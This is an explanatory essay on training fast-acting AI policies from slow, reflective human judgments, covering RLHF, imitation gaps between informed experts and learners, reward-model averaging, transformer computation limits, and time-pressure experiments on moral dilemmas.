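# Reflective labels used to train policies that must act quickly

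## Slow judgments as training data for fast systems

Many AI systems learn from human judgments that took longer to make than the systems have to act. A person reads two candidate answers, compares them and marks one as better. A model trained on many such judgments may then have to answer a caller within a second, or steer a car around an obstacle even faster. Whether this loses anything important depends partly on how the model learns and partly on whether people judge differently when they have time than when they are rushed.

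*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory textbook by Lambert, gives the example of a user who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking, along with two possible replies. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests one quick practice run and a rest. Suppose a paid worker is asked to choose between them. The worker rereads both, tries to imagine how the blunt reply would affect someone in worse shape than the message suggests, checks the instructions and, after several minutes, picks the warmer one. Some months later, a voice assistant receives a nearly identical message and has about a second to respond.

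OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped the company prepare its chatbot for users with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the model. Some wrote ideal replies, and some rated the replies of different models. OpenAI identified the updated model as GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default. The announcement does not report how long the clinicians' work took, but writing an ideal reply to a person in crisis takes more than a few seconds. Since July 2026 OpenAI has also offered a voice model, GPT-Live, whose safety training uses the same infrastructure as that of its flagship models, according to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

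### From a verdict to a policy

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a trained system uses to pick an action or an answer in a given situation. A chatbot's policy maps the conversation so far to a reply, and a self-driving car's policy maps sensor readings to a path. A fast policy must act within a short deadline or without intermediate reasoning steps.

Labels are the judgments used in training, and raters are the people who supply them, though another AI model can supply labels too. A reflective label is one that a rater gives with the time and means to deliberate. A snap label is a judgment or recorded choice that someone made quickly, with little or no deliberation, such as a driver's swerve that is included in a training set.

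The best-known way of turning labels into a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps. First, developers take a model that has learned only to continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it responds to requests. Next, they collect comparisons. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, a rater picks the best one, and a second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply. Finally, the first model generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters don't see the new replies in this step, so the scores serve as estimates of what raters would have preferred.

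Training data preserves very little of the rater's work. Some interfaces offer an eight-point scale for showing how strongly the rater prefers one reply to the other, but according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, developers who use such scales still reduce the answer to a binary signal before they train the reward model. Several minutes of reading and doubt become one bit, which shows only that the rater preferred one reply to the other, and both may be poor. The data includes the prompt, the replies and the verdict, but not the time the rater spent, unless someone records it separately.

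An ideal reply, like those OpenAI's clinicians wrote, is a richer label than a preference between two replies because it shows the model what to say. It fits most naturally into the first step.

By 2026, RLHF was only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. No program can check whether a reply to a panicking person was right, so human preferences still matter so much for cases like the opening one.

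### Systems that have to be quick

Chat models that answer without written reasoning are the most familiar fast policies. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a language model produces before its answer, and producing it takes time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that people who talk to ChatGPT can choose Instant for fast responses, or Medium or High for more thinking. The default text model in May 2026 was GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

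Voice assistants have a tighter deadline because people notice silences. The system in *HiThink Turn* (2026) has a mean end-to-end delay of 0.625 seconds. *DuplexSLA* (2026) presents a model that can listen while it speaks and reports a delay of about 0.30 seconds. GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, it passes the question to a slower model and keeps the conversation going in the meantime.

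Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026), in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation*, built a similar split into a guide robot for a Japanese shopping mall. A small language model fills the silence with a few words, and a larger one composes the real answer. To limit the damage from guessing a visitor's meaning too early, the designers capped the opening words at ten Japanese characters and ruled out new information, concrete suggestions and strong agreement.

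Arrangements like these leave the fast policy with less to do, but with the panicking user it still has to decide within a second what to say first and whether to call the slower model. Some of the slow work can also happen beforehand. At OpenAI, a model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes on worrying conversations, and ChatGPT can use those notes in later conversations when a serious safety concern arises.

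In GPT-Live, content filters check both the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. The system can then redirect or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. A filter has far fewer options than a chatbot, but its verdict does little good if it arrives after the harmful sentence is over.

Robot controllers are orders of magnitude faster. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes three layers. The top layer reasons slowly about goals and language. Below it, a network turns camera images, touch and joint positions into movement targets 200 times a second. The lowest layer issues commands for balance and contact a thousand times a second.

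Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes models that reason about images in language as too slow for real-time control, so the company's self-driving cars pair such a model with a faster component that merges camera, lidar and radar data. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car.

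Waymo also relies on distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower process. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's largest "teacher" models are too big to run on a vehicle in real time, so it distils them into smaller "student" models that can. This resembles the opening case, with a large model in place of the rater. A separate onboard layer then checks the paths that the driving model proposes.

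### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

In psychology, dual-process theory accounts for the difference between the worker's several minutes of thought and an off-the-cuff reply. It holds that human judgment draws on two sorts of mental process. Evans, in *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, describes Type 1 as fast, automatic and high in capacity, and Type 2 as slow, controlled and low in capacity. The worker uses Type 1 processing to sense at once that the blunt reply is cold, and Type 2 to work out what a more fragile reader might do after reading it.

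*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines the two types of processing by features other than speed. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that the right trigger starts them and they run to completion by themselves. They produce a default response, which stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes. The defining features of Type 2 are that it supports hypothetical thinking, or thinking about what might be so, and that it relies heavily on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they work with it. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on the theory, stresses the difference between these defining features and those that only tend to accompany them, such as the slowness of Type 2. *Why It Matters* (2013), a commentary on the paper, adds that a trigger may also set off Type 2 processes automatically,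 although they need working memory to finish.

A reflective label is one that a rater produces under conditions that allow Type 2 processing. An employer can arrange those conditions but can do little to make raters reflect, and a rater given ten minutes may still go with a first impression. Dual-process theory is also disputed, particularly as an account of moral judgment.

Waymo and Figure call the quick part of their systems "System 1" and the slow part "System 2", after a popular version of dual-process theory. Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2020), warn that machines do not think fast and slow in the sense that people do, even if the analogy guides the people who build them. A policy is fast because it has a deadline or omits reasoning steps, and neither shows whether its inner workings resemble a human gut reaction.

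### Three clocks

"Fast" and "slow" judgment can refer to three lengths of time: how long a rater takes to choose a label, how long a policy has to act, and how long a person would have had in the policy's place.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset, contains 4,021 short stretches of driving with rare events, such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter. At chosen moments, expert raters scored three possible paths for the next five seconds from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). Xu and colleagues use the scores to test driving models, though a developer could train on similar scores. Experts scoring a recorded scene can take as long as the job allows, while an onboard computer has a fraction of a second to respond. A human driver who met the scooter on the road might have had a second or two, including the time it took to notice it.

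The opening case is different. The rater took minutes and the assistant has a second, but a friend on the phone would have had more leeway than either the assistant or the driver. Friends can say "hm", ask a question back, or call again in the morning. A counsellor answering in writing might have had half an hour. The time a person is allowed depends on the situation, not on the speed of the machine in it.

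People make bad arguments when they confuse how long a driver, a rater and a deployed system each have to decide. The fact that a car acts in milliseconds doesn't mean it should do what a driver would do on instinct, because that instinct comes from the driver's time limit and brain, which the car doesn't share. Similarly, a policy trained on careful raters' judgments doesn't itself deliberate, since all the deliberation took place before the system went into use.

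Seconds are a poor unit for comparing human and machine thinking. Bonnefon and Rahwan draw an analogy with lifespans. Fifteen years is short for a human and long for a dog, and fifteen seconds of thinking may be short for a human and long for a machine. They also distinguish learning from applying what a model has learned. Training can take weeks and still produce a system that responds at once, so none of the three clocks includes training time.

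### Four combinations

Leaving aside the time a person would have had, labels and policies can each be slow or fast.

| | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflective labels** | Clinicians' considered ratings train a chat model that answers at once | The same ratings train a model that writes out its reasoning first |
| **Snap labels** | Recordings of human movement train a robot's balance controller | Users' quick thumbs-up clicks train a model that reasons at length |

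Fast policies are commonly trained on snap labels wherever machines learn from recorded behaviour. Figure trained its balance layer on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and people don't deliberate about how to shift their weight while carrying a bowl. Waymo says it once relied heavily on data from manual driving, which would include its drivers' reflexive actions. It now has far more data from its cars' own driving. Thumbs-up buttons provide snap labels for chat models, although some developers use the clicks only to compare models, not to train them.

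This section mainly concerns fast policies trained on reflective labels. Bonnefon and Rahwan describe this as the usual division of labour for high-stakes decisions, in which the machine thinks fast and humans think slow, either by pondering a dilemma before the machine faces it or by correcting the machine afterwards. This assumes that the humans really do think slowly, which paid raters may not. The reverse pairing, a slow policy trained on snap labels, can help show where errors come from. If a model with ample time to reason still repeats the errors of hasty raters, it learned them from the labels, and giving it more time will not by itself correct them.

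It remains unclear whether an assistant that must answer in one second can reproduce a slow judgment. The worker's preference may have depended on something easy to detect, such as a sympathetic opening, or on a guess about how a fragile person would take the blunt reply. A policy might learn to favor sympathetic openings without learning to predict how a fragile person would react, and on most messages nobody would see the difference.

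Even if a fast system can learn to reproduce a worker's slow judgments, should it? The worker had nobody in distress on the line, and several minutes of reflection may correct a bad first reaction or talk the worker out of a sound one. People tend to forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in an instant, but it is much less clear that they should forgive a company that chose the swerve months earlier, with time to think.

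## What a fast policy can learn from a slow judgment

Whether an assistant with one second can reproduce a judgment that took several minutes depends on what went into it. Let *x* be the situation, such as the panicking user's message, and let *z* be whatever a slow thinker works out or looks up before judging it. For the worker who chose the warmer reply, *z* was a guess about how fragile the person who wrote the message was. The label depends on both *x* and *z*, but the fast policy can use only *o*, which is what it extracts from *x* before its deadline.

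There are two reasons the policy may be unable to use *z*. Sometimes *x* doesn't contain it, for example because the rater read the rest of the conversation and saw how the user reacted. In other cases *x* contains enough to work out *z*, but doing so takes more computation than the deadline allows. A chess position contains all the information a player needs to find the best move, but a player with one second still has to guess. Extra time would help in the second case but not the first. In both cases, the policy meets many situations that it can't tell apart but that have different right answers.

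### Copying and reward

Developers can train a policy to copy labels, such as ideal replies that clinicians write for a chat model. They can also let the policy act and reward it according to reflective judgments of what it did. The two methods lead to different behaviour when the policy cannot access *z*.

Consider all the situations that share the same *o*, and let *q*(*a*) be the share of them in which the label is action *a*. Training by copying usually minimises cross-entropy, which penalises the policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. If the policy gives action *a* the probability π(*a*), its average penalty is

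−Σ *q*(*a*) log π(*a*), summed over all actions *a*.

This sum splits into two parts. One is the entropy of *q*, which the policy can't change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *q* and π, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical. The best possible copier therefore has

π(*a* | *o*) = P(label = *a* | *o*).

A fast policy trained to copy slow judgments learns the average label for messages it can't tell apart with the computation it has. If raters chose the warm reply for 70% of a group of such messages, a policy that fits the labels as well as it can will give the warm reply to that group 70% of the time.

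With reward, the policy tries an action and someone who has *z* scores it. Write the score as *R*(*x*, *z*, *a*). Training then favours the action with the highest average score over the situations that look alike:

choose the *a* that maximises E[*R*(*x*, *z*, *a*) | *o*].

Copying averages the experts' choices, while reward training averages the scores of each action and then picks one. The difference matters most for actions such as asking a question, slowing down or deferring to a slower model. An expert who already has *z* seldom needs these actions, so they rarely appear in the labels and a policy that copies well rarely takes them, even though they can be the best choice for an actor who lacks *z*.

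### Gambling and deferring

Suppose there are two equally likely hidden cases that the policy can't tell apart. Each case has a different right act. The right act scores 1, the wrong act scores −3, and deferring scores 0.2 in both cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Act B | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Defer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An expert who knows the case never defers and always scores 1, so half of the expert's labels are A and half are B. A policy that copies these labels without knowing the case picks A or B at random and averages −1. A policy rewarded according to the expert's verdicts on the policy's own actions learns that A and B each average −1, so it defers and scores 0.2. The copying policy scores 2 points less than the expert. It loses 0.8 of those points because it doesn't know the case, which is unavoidable, and the other 1.2 because it copies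 the labels.

If partial clues tell the policy that one case has probability *p*, acting on that case earns an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. This is more than the 0.2 for deferring when *p* is above 0.8, so a reward-trained policy acts above 80% and defers otherwise. The copier never defers, and even at 90% it takes the less likely act one time in ten. Its average at 90% is therefore 0.28, compared with 0.6 for a policy that always takes the likelier act. Developers could close that gap by making the copier always choose its most probable action, but it still wouldn't defer at 50%.

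The expert's knowledge helps with scoring, because only someone who knows the case can see that half of the gambles end badly, but it can also distort the scores. Suppose the raters have seen the answer, so the right act looks obvious to them and deferring looks weak. They score deferring at −2, although its real worth is still 0.2. The reward-trained policy then gambles, because −1 is higher than −2, and it ends up with the same real average as the copier. Any score below −1 for deferring would have this effect. The −2 is assumed for the example, not measured from real raters, but a real rater might make the same kind of mistake. If the assistant asks the panicking user how the last few weeks have been, a rater who knows that the user only had ordinary nerves may mark the question down as a waste of time.

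Reward training protects against gambling only if the raters score an action by the information available to the actor at the time, rather than by its outcome. Courts face a similar choice when they judge people who acted in an emergency.

### The imitation gap

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied learners that copy better-informed experts. They proved the averaging result above for this setting and called the difference between the expert's policy and the learner's the imitation gap.

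A clear example is a game called Poisoned Doors. The first door opens only with a long code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other doors, chosen at random each round, gives 2, and each of the rest gives −2. An expert who knows where the good door is opens it at once. A learner that copies this expert without knowing where the good door is picks among the unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of about −0.67 when there are four doors in total. The learner's best policy is to enter the code and take the 1, which the expert never does.

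In the Poisoned Doors experiments, the best copying methods scored −0.59 on average, and reward training alone scored 0. Reward training struggles here because the policy has to enter the whole code by chance before it receives any reward for it. This weakness doesn't appear in the two-case example, where the policy can learn the value of deferring just by trying it. A good deferral in conversation may be closer to the code than to a simple button, because a well-judged question takes many words and a policy that never produces one can't earn a reward for it. Copying first and switching to reward afterwards didn't solve the problem either, since the policy then has to unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors.

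ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues propose, scored 1. It adds a second output to the learner's network and trains it only to predict the expert's action from the learner's observations. The main policy learns mostly by copying the expert when this prediction is close to the expert's action, and mostly from reward when it is far off. A developer could use the same measure to find out which reflective labels a fast policy might be able to reproduce, although a poor prediction might also mean that the raters were inconsistent.

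Copying did well in other tasks. In one game, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into rivers of lava. Copying scored 0.88 out of 1 and reward training alone scored 0, partly because an expert gives guidance at every step while the reward comes only at the end. When agents had to find named objects in simulated rooms, reward training alone did slightly better than ADVISOR, with a success rate of 31.6% against 29.9%.

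The size of the expert's advantage matters too. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the expert and the learner could see in a grid game where the goal was hidden in a corner. Learners came close to their best possible performance when they copied an expert who saw as far as they did, but did much worse when the expert saw even a little further. The largest differences did not consistently produce the worst results. Learning from an expert who sees more can therefore hurt the learner's performance, even if all the expert's choices are right.

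*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls teachers of this kind "inimitable." One response, proposed in *RAIL* (2026), is to train the teacher to act only on information that the student can also recover from its own observations. The equivalent for human raters would be to hide from them whatever the deployed assistant couldn't see. Their scores for deferring would become fairer, but they would learn less about which replies turned out well, so their scores for the two acts in the example might become less accurate.

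*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of methods in which a language model teaches itself, borrows a rule from robotics that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. Their example is *Learning by Cheating*, in which a driving agent that sees the exact layout of the scene teaches another agent that has only a camera. This works because the camera image contains enough information to recover the layout. A careful rater could teach a fast assistant in the same way if the signs of fragility that took the rater minutes to find can be detected from the message, and the assistant can detect them in time.

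Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a similar gap in a language model trained to copy its own better-informed answers. They gave the model mathematics problems, sometimes with a full solution in the prompt. With the solution in view, its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,900, and markers of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from about 180 per answer to 9. They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each type. The original model scored 54.8% on AIME24, a competition test. Training on the unaided answers lowered the score to 51.0%, and training on the answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. In another experiment, training the model with a reward for correct answers raised its score to 56.0%.

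Expressions of doubt play much the same role here as deferring does in the two-case example, since they help a solver who lacks the solution but not a writer who has it. The comparison with fast policies is limited because the model in this experiment had ample time to reason and lacked only information. Kim and colleagues also note that the same general approach rapidly improves performance in chemistry, where the training tasks are less varied. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that showing the teacher more of the solution reduces the number of points at which a reasoning model's text could branch, but has little effect on models tuned to follow instructions directly. Chat models that answer at once may therefore avoid this harm, if only because they wrote few expressions of doubt to begin with.

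### From rater to reward model to policy

RLHF compresses a rater's slow judgment twice. It first trains a reward model that has no access to the rater's thoughts, and then trains a policy that can use only what it computes before it must act.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the step from rater to reward model. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the day of the week. What a rater worked out while deliberating also fits this definition. The paper proves that what the reward model learns depends on the form of the labels. If raters give numerical scores and the reward model is fitted by the standard method of least squares, it learns each reply's average score over the hidden context. In the two-case example, it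 would learn −1 for each act and 0.2 for deferring, so the policy would still defer.

RLHF usually relies on comparisons between replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on comparisons in the standard way ranks replies by their Borda count, a term from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another reply, so it doesn't measure how much better the winner was. In their example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants have well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, but a few need the grant badly. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, even though mentioning it has the higher average value.

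Something similar happens to deferring. In case 1, a rater who makes no mistakes ranks A first, deferring second and B last. In case 2, the order is reversed. Across the two cases, each option wins half of its comparisons, so all three have the same Borda count, and the reward model gives the same score to a safe deferral and a gamble that goes badly wrong half of the time. This is true whether the raters think deferring is worth 0.2 or −2, because it comes second in both cases.

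Oddly, less reliable raters would give the reward model more to go on. The standard assumption about comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people sometimes pick the worse option and do so more often when the two are close. The probability of choosing *a* over *b* is

e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)),

where *u* is the value of each option to the rater. With the scores in the example, raters of this sort would prefer deferring to act A about 64% of the time. If hindsight made them value deferring at −2, they would prefer act A about 61% of the time. Their mistakes reveal how far apart the options are. Longer deliberation could make raters more consistent and so remove some of this information, unless developers also ask them how strongly they prefer one reply and use the answer in training.

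Comparisons do recover the right order when the hidden context shifts the value of every option in the same random way. The two-case example breaks that condition because deferring has a fixed value, while the value of each act swings between 1 and −3. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the order of average values from comparisons in every case, even with unlimited data.

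"Distributional Preference Learning" proposes training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that the raters' judgments depended on something the model wasn't shown, and a cautious developer can then use the low end of the range as the reply's score. The paper tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. With cautious scoring, one version of the new method did so 13.4% of the time, though it was 2 percentage points less accurate in judging helpfulness. Training a fast policy on cautious scores would favor replies that are acceptable whatever the rater found out.

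The second compression happens between the reward model and the policy. A reward model reads a finished reply, which is often easier than writing one, and some reward models reason in writing before they give a score. The policy benefits from this only on average across situations it can't tell apart. This averaging does no extra damage if the reward model's scores are correct averages and the reward model can detect everything the policy can, since an average of averages is the overall average. But if the reward model misses something the policy can detect, the policy isn't rewarded for using it. A voice assistant might hear that a user is close to tears, but a reward model that reads only transcripts can't reward it for responding to the voice.

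Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, has no separate reward model. It trains the policy on fixed pairs of answers, making the answer the rater preferred more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike a policy that only copies, one trained with DPO learns from rejected answers too, so it can learn that deferring is better than a gamble. But it doesn't receive verdicts on its own new actions, as it would with a reward model, and if none of the pairs includes a deferral, it has no direct evidence of what deferring is worth. Both compressions happen in one step, because the policy itself has to account for the raters' choices with whatever it can compute. The problem with comparisons remains, and error-free raters would still leave all three options tied.

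### The limits of a single forward pass

So far, *o* has been whatever the policy extracts from *x*. There are theorems about how much a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can extract. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence, and each layer processes all parts of the input in parallel. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so later passes can build on the results of earlier ones.

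*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of written steps changes what a transformer of fixed depth can compute. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems solvable with a very small (logarithmic) working memory |
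| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide in one reading of the input, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. These circuits can count and take majority votes. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, they can't follow a long sequence of changes in which each depends on the one before. The results in the table also assume technical details about the transformer, such as how precisely it stores numbers.

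*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision, as real ones do. Without written steps, these transformers can't tell whether a sufficiently long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With *T* written steps, they can simulate any circuit with *T* gates. In the proof, the transformer writes down the output of one gate at a time and reads back earlier outputs as needed.

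Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to track five items through repeated rearrangements and give their final positions. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each move could solve the problem.

These are mainly results about the worst case, and a policy that fails on a few strange inputs may still be good enough. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask how often a transformer can be right on average. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth can reach on it, and prove that a transformer limited to a constant number of passes can't exceed this ceiling however it is trained, whether by copying or by reward. On a harder task related to the shell game, with 60 possible answers, their small transformers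 were right every time when they wrote out the steps, on sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

Depth still helped a good deal. Without written steps, a two-layer model could track about the first 8 moves, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows theoretically that a transformer can solve tracking problems of this kind without writing anything if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input's length then requires only a fixed number of extra layers, so the limits may not matter much for short inputs.

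A chat model that answers without written reasoning still uses more than one pass, because every word of its reply takes at least one and later words can build on earlier ones. The single-pass limit applies most strictly to decisions made in one go, such as a content filter's verdict, the first word of a reply, or the choice to call a slower model. He and colleagues discuss a commercial model built for such decisions, including classification and guardrails, and expect one pass to be enough for them. They also apply their result to reward models that check written reasoning in a single pass. Such a model can check the reasoning only if each step follows from the earlier ones without much hidden work, so it can't verify a long argument from its conclusion alone.

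### Moral judgments and long chains of steps

These theorems cover shuffled items, paths through networks and logical circuits, and none of them shows that moral judgment needs written steps. To apply them to moral judgment, someone would have to define a set of moral questions with a right answer for each input, then prove that finding the answers takes a chain of dependent steps that grows with the length of the question. But a message from someone nervous about a presentation, for example, is a few sentences long, and people do not agree on the right answer.

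Even if some moral problem turned out to be serial in this sense, a fast policy might still get nearly all real cases right. He and colleagues point out that, in general, every shallow circuit can fail on some of a task's inputs even though one of them succeeds on almost all the rest. They don't know the highest score a fast policy could reach even on standard mathematics tests. When they erased the written reasoning of four models on one of these tests, MATH-500, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. Nobody has calculated the highest score possible on a set of moral judgments.

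It is also unclear how much of a rater's slow thinking consists of long chains. The worker may have spent much of the time before choosing the warmer reply searching for relevant experience, and training on many such cases could turn that search into quick recognition, just as a chess master sees at a glance what a beginner has to work out. Other judgments look more like the shell game. Deciding who broke faith with whom in a long family quarrel may require following a series of promises, releases and new promises in order. If fast policies have a hard limit in moral matters, it seems more likely to appear in cases like that than in the choice between a blunt reply and a kind one.

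A policy may fail to learn the judgment even when no theoretical barrier prevents it. He and colleagues included one puzzle that a shallow circuit can solve completely. At 128 moves, their transformers that answered without writing out steps got only a quarter of the answers right, because training hadn't found that solution.

Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, gives a small example closer to human judgment. Anthony trained a tiny network to predict how people answer 64 classic logic puzzles, using a very limited "intuition" path and a separate, larger "deliberation" path. The correlation with people's answers was 0.73 for intuition and 0.82 for deliberation. The gap was largest for the answer "no valid conclusion" (0.44 versus 0.71). The deliberation path had almost three times as many adjustable parameters, so its size may explain part of the advantage. Still, the intuition path was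 poor at predicting when people would decline to draw a conclusion. The two-case example assumed that the policy could tell it was facing even odds. A real policy also has to work that out before its deadline, and if it can't, it won't know when to defer.

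## Experiments that limit the time for a moral judgment

Whether a fast policy learns from snap labels or reflective ones matters little unless people reach different verdicts in one second than in several minutes. Psychologists have tested this for moral questions by hurrying people, making them wait, or occupying their minds with a second task. Most of the experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. These dilemmas have little in common with a message from someone nervous about a presentation, but they require a yes-or-no answer, so researchers can easily count how often time changes it.

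### The switch, the footbridge and Greene's account

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and the only way to save them is to hit a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but people accept hitting the switch far more often than pushing the stranger. Psychologists call accepting the harm the utilitarian choice, because it saves more people, and refusing it the deontological choice, because it respects a moral rule against killing.

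The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process account of moral judgment, which grew out of a brain-imaging study he and colleagues published in 2001. The thought of manhandling someone triggers a quick emotional response that pushes people to refuse. To accept the harm, they have to override that response with slower, controlled reasoning about lives saved and lost. Hitting a switch is too remote from the victim to trigger much emotion, so people have little to override.

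Overriding an emotional response takes time, so if Greene is right, hurried people should be more likely than unhurried ones to refuse to sacrifice one person for several in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge. Haste should make little difference in "impersonal" ones such as the switch.

Jonathan Haidt holds that moral judgments come mainly from intuition and that people find reasons for them afterwards. If so, extra time should seldom change a verdict. Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron think that both sides of a dilemma come to mind from the start, and that the one a person chooses depends on the person and the dilemma.

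### A busy mind and a countdown

In 2008, Greene and colleagues gave 82 people dilemmas to read while a stream of digits scrolled across the screen. In one condition, the participants also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers by about 0.75 seconds and had no effect on the speed of deontological ones, which fits the idea that utilitarian answers take more effort. But people gave each answer about as often with the extra task as without it, so labels collected from their answers would have been much the same.

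In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave 67 psychology students up to 35 seconds to read each dilemma before a new screen asked whether the action was morally right. Half of the students then had at most 8 seconds to answer, and the others had to think for 3 minutes. In dilemmas where someone had to harm a person physically as a means of saving others, such as throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat, the hurried students answered no 52% of the time and the others 31%. Time made no reliable difference when the physical harm was only a side effect (21% against 26%) or when the dilemma was impersonal (42% against 35%).

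A second experiment, with 80 students, replaced the time limits with instructions. Half were told to answer quickly and intuitively, and half could deliberate as long as they liked. In the same lifeboat-type dilemmas, the refusal rate was 50% in the quick group and 32% in the deliberating group, almost exactly as before. The deliberating students took only about 12 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for the quick group. If the result holds, most of the change happens in the first few seconds of extra thought, at least with questions this short, and a rater who spends several more minutes may gain little.

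Reasoning may not have caused the change. Suter and Hertwig also had 34 students spend 3 minutes on a distraction and then answer intuitively. These students refused 31% of the time in the lifeboat-type dilemmas, the same rate as students who had deliberated for 3 minutes. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought caused the change, but the first emotional reaction may have faded.

The evidence for the effect comes from three dilemmas and groups of 33 to 40 students. Random clicking would also produce a refusal rate near 50%. But the hurried students in the first experiment refused only 21% of the time when the harm was a side effect, so they can't have been clicking at random throughout.

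### A larger test

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, repeated the comparison with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. They gave 543 people at most 35 seconds to answer each dilemma and made the other 559 wait 35 seconds before answering. In a separate experiment, 143 Swedish students answered under a mental load and 168 without one. Some of those under load had first watched a video while trying to ignore words on the screen, and others also had to hold seven-digit numbers in memory. Everyone judged the switch and footbridge cases, a lifeboat case, and a case in which a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one.

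| Share accepting the harm | Hurried | Delayed | Under load | No load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Hospital fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, victim will die anyway | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, victim would otherwise live | – | – | 23% | 18% |
| All dilemmas | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Chance could easily explain both overall differences, and they point in opposite directions. The footbridge result fits Greene's theory least well, because the footbridge is the standard example of an emotional dilemma and hurried people were more willing to push. Of the three dilemmas behind Suter and Hertwig's effect, only the lifeboat was also tested here. Answers to it shifted in the direction they found, but by 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 for their three dilemmas together.

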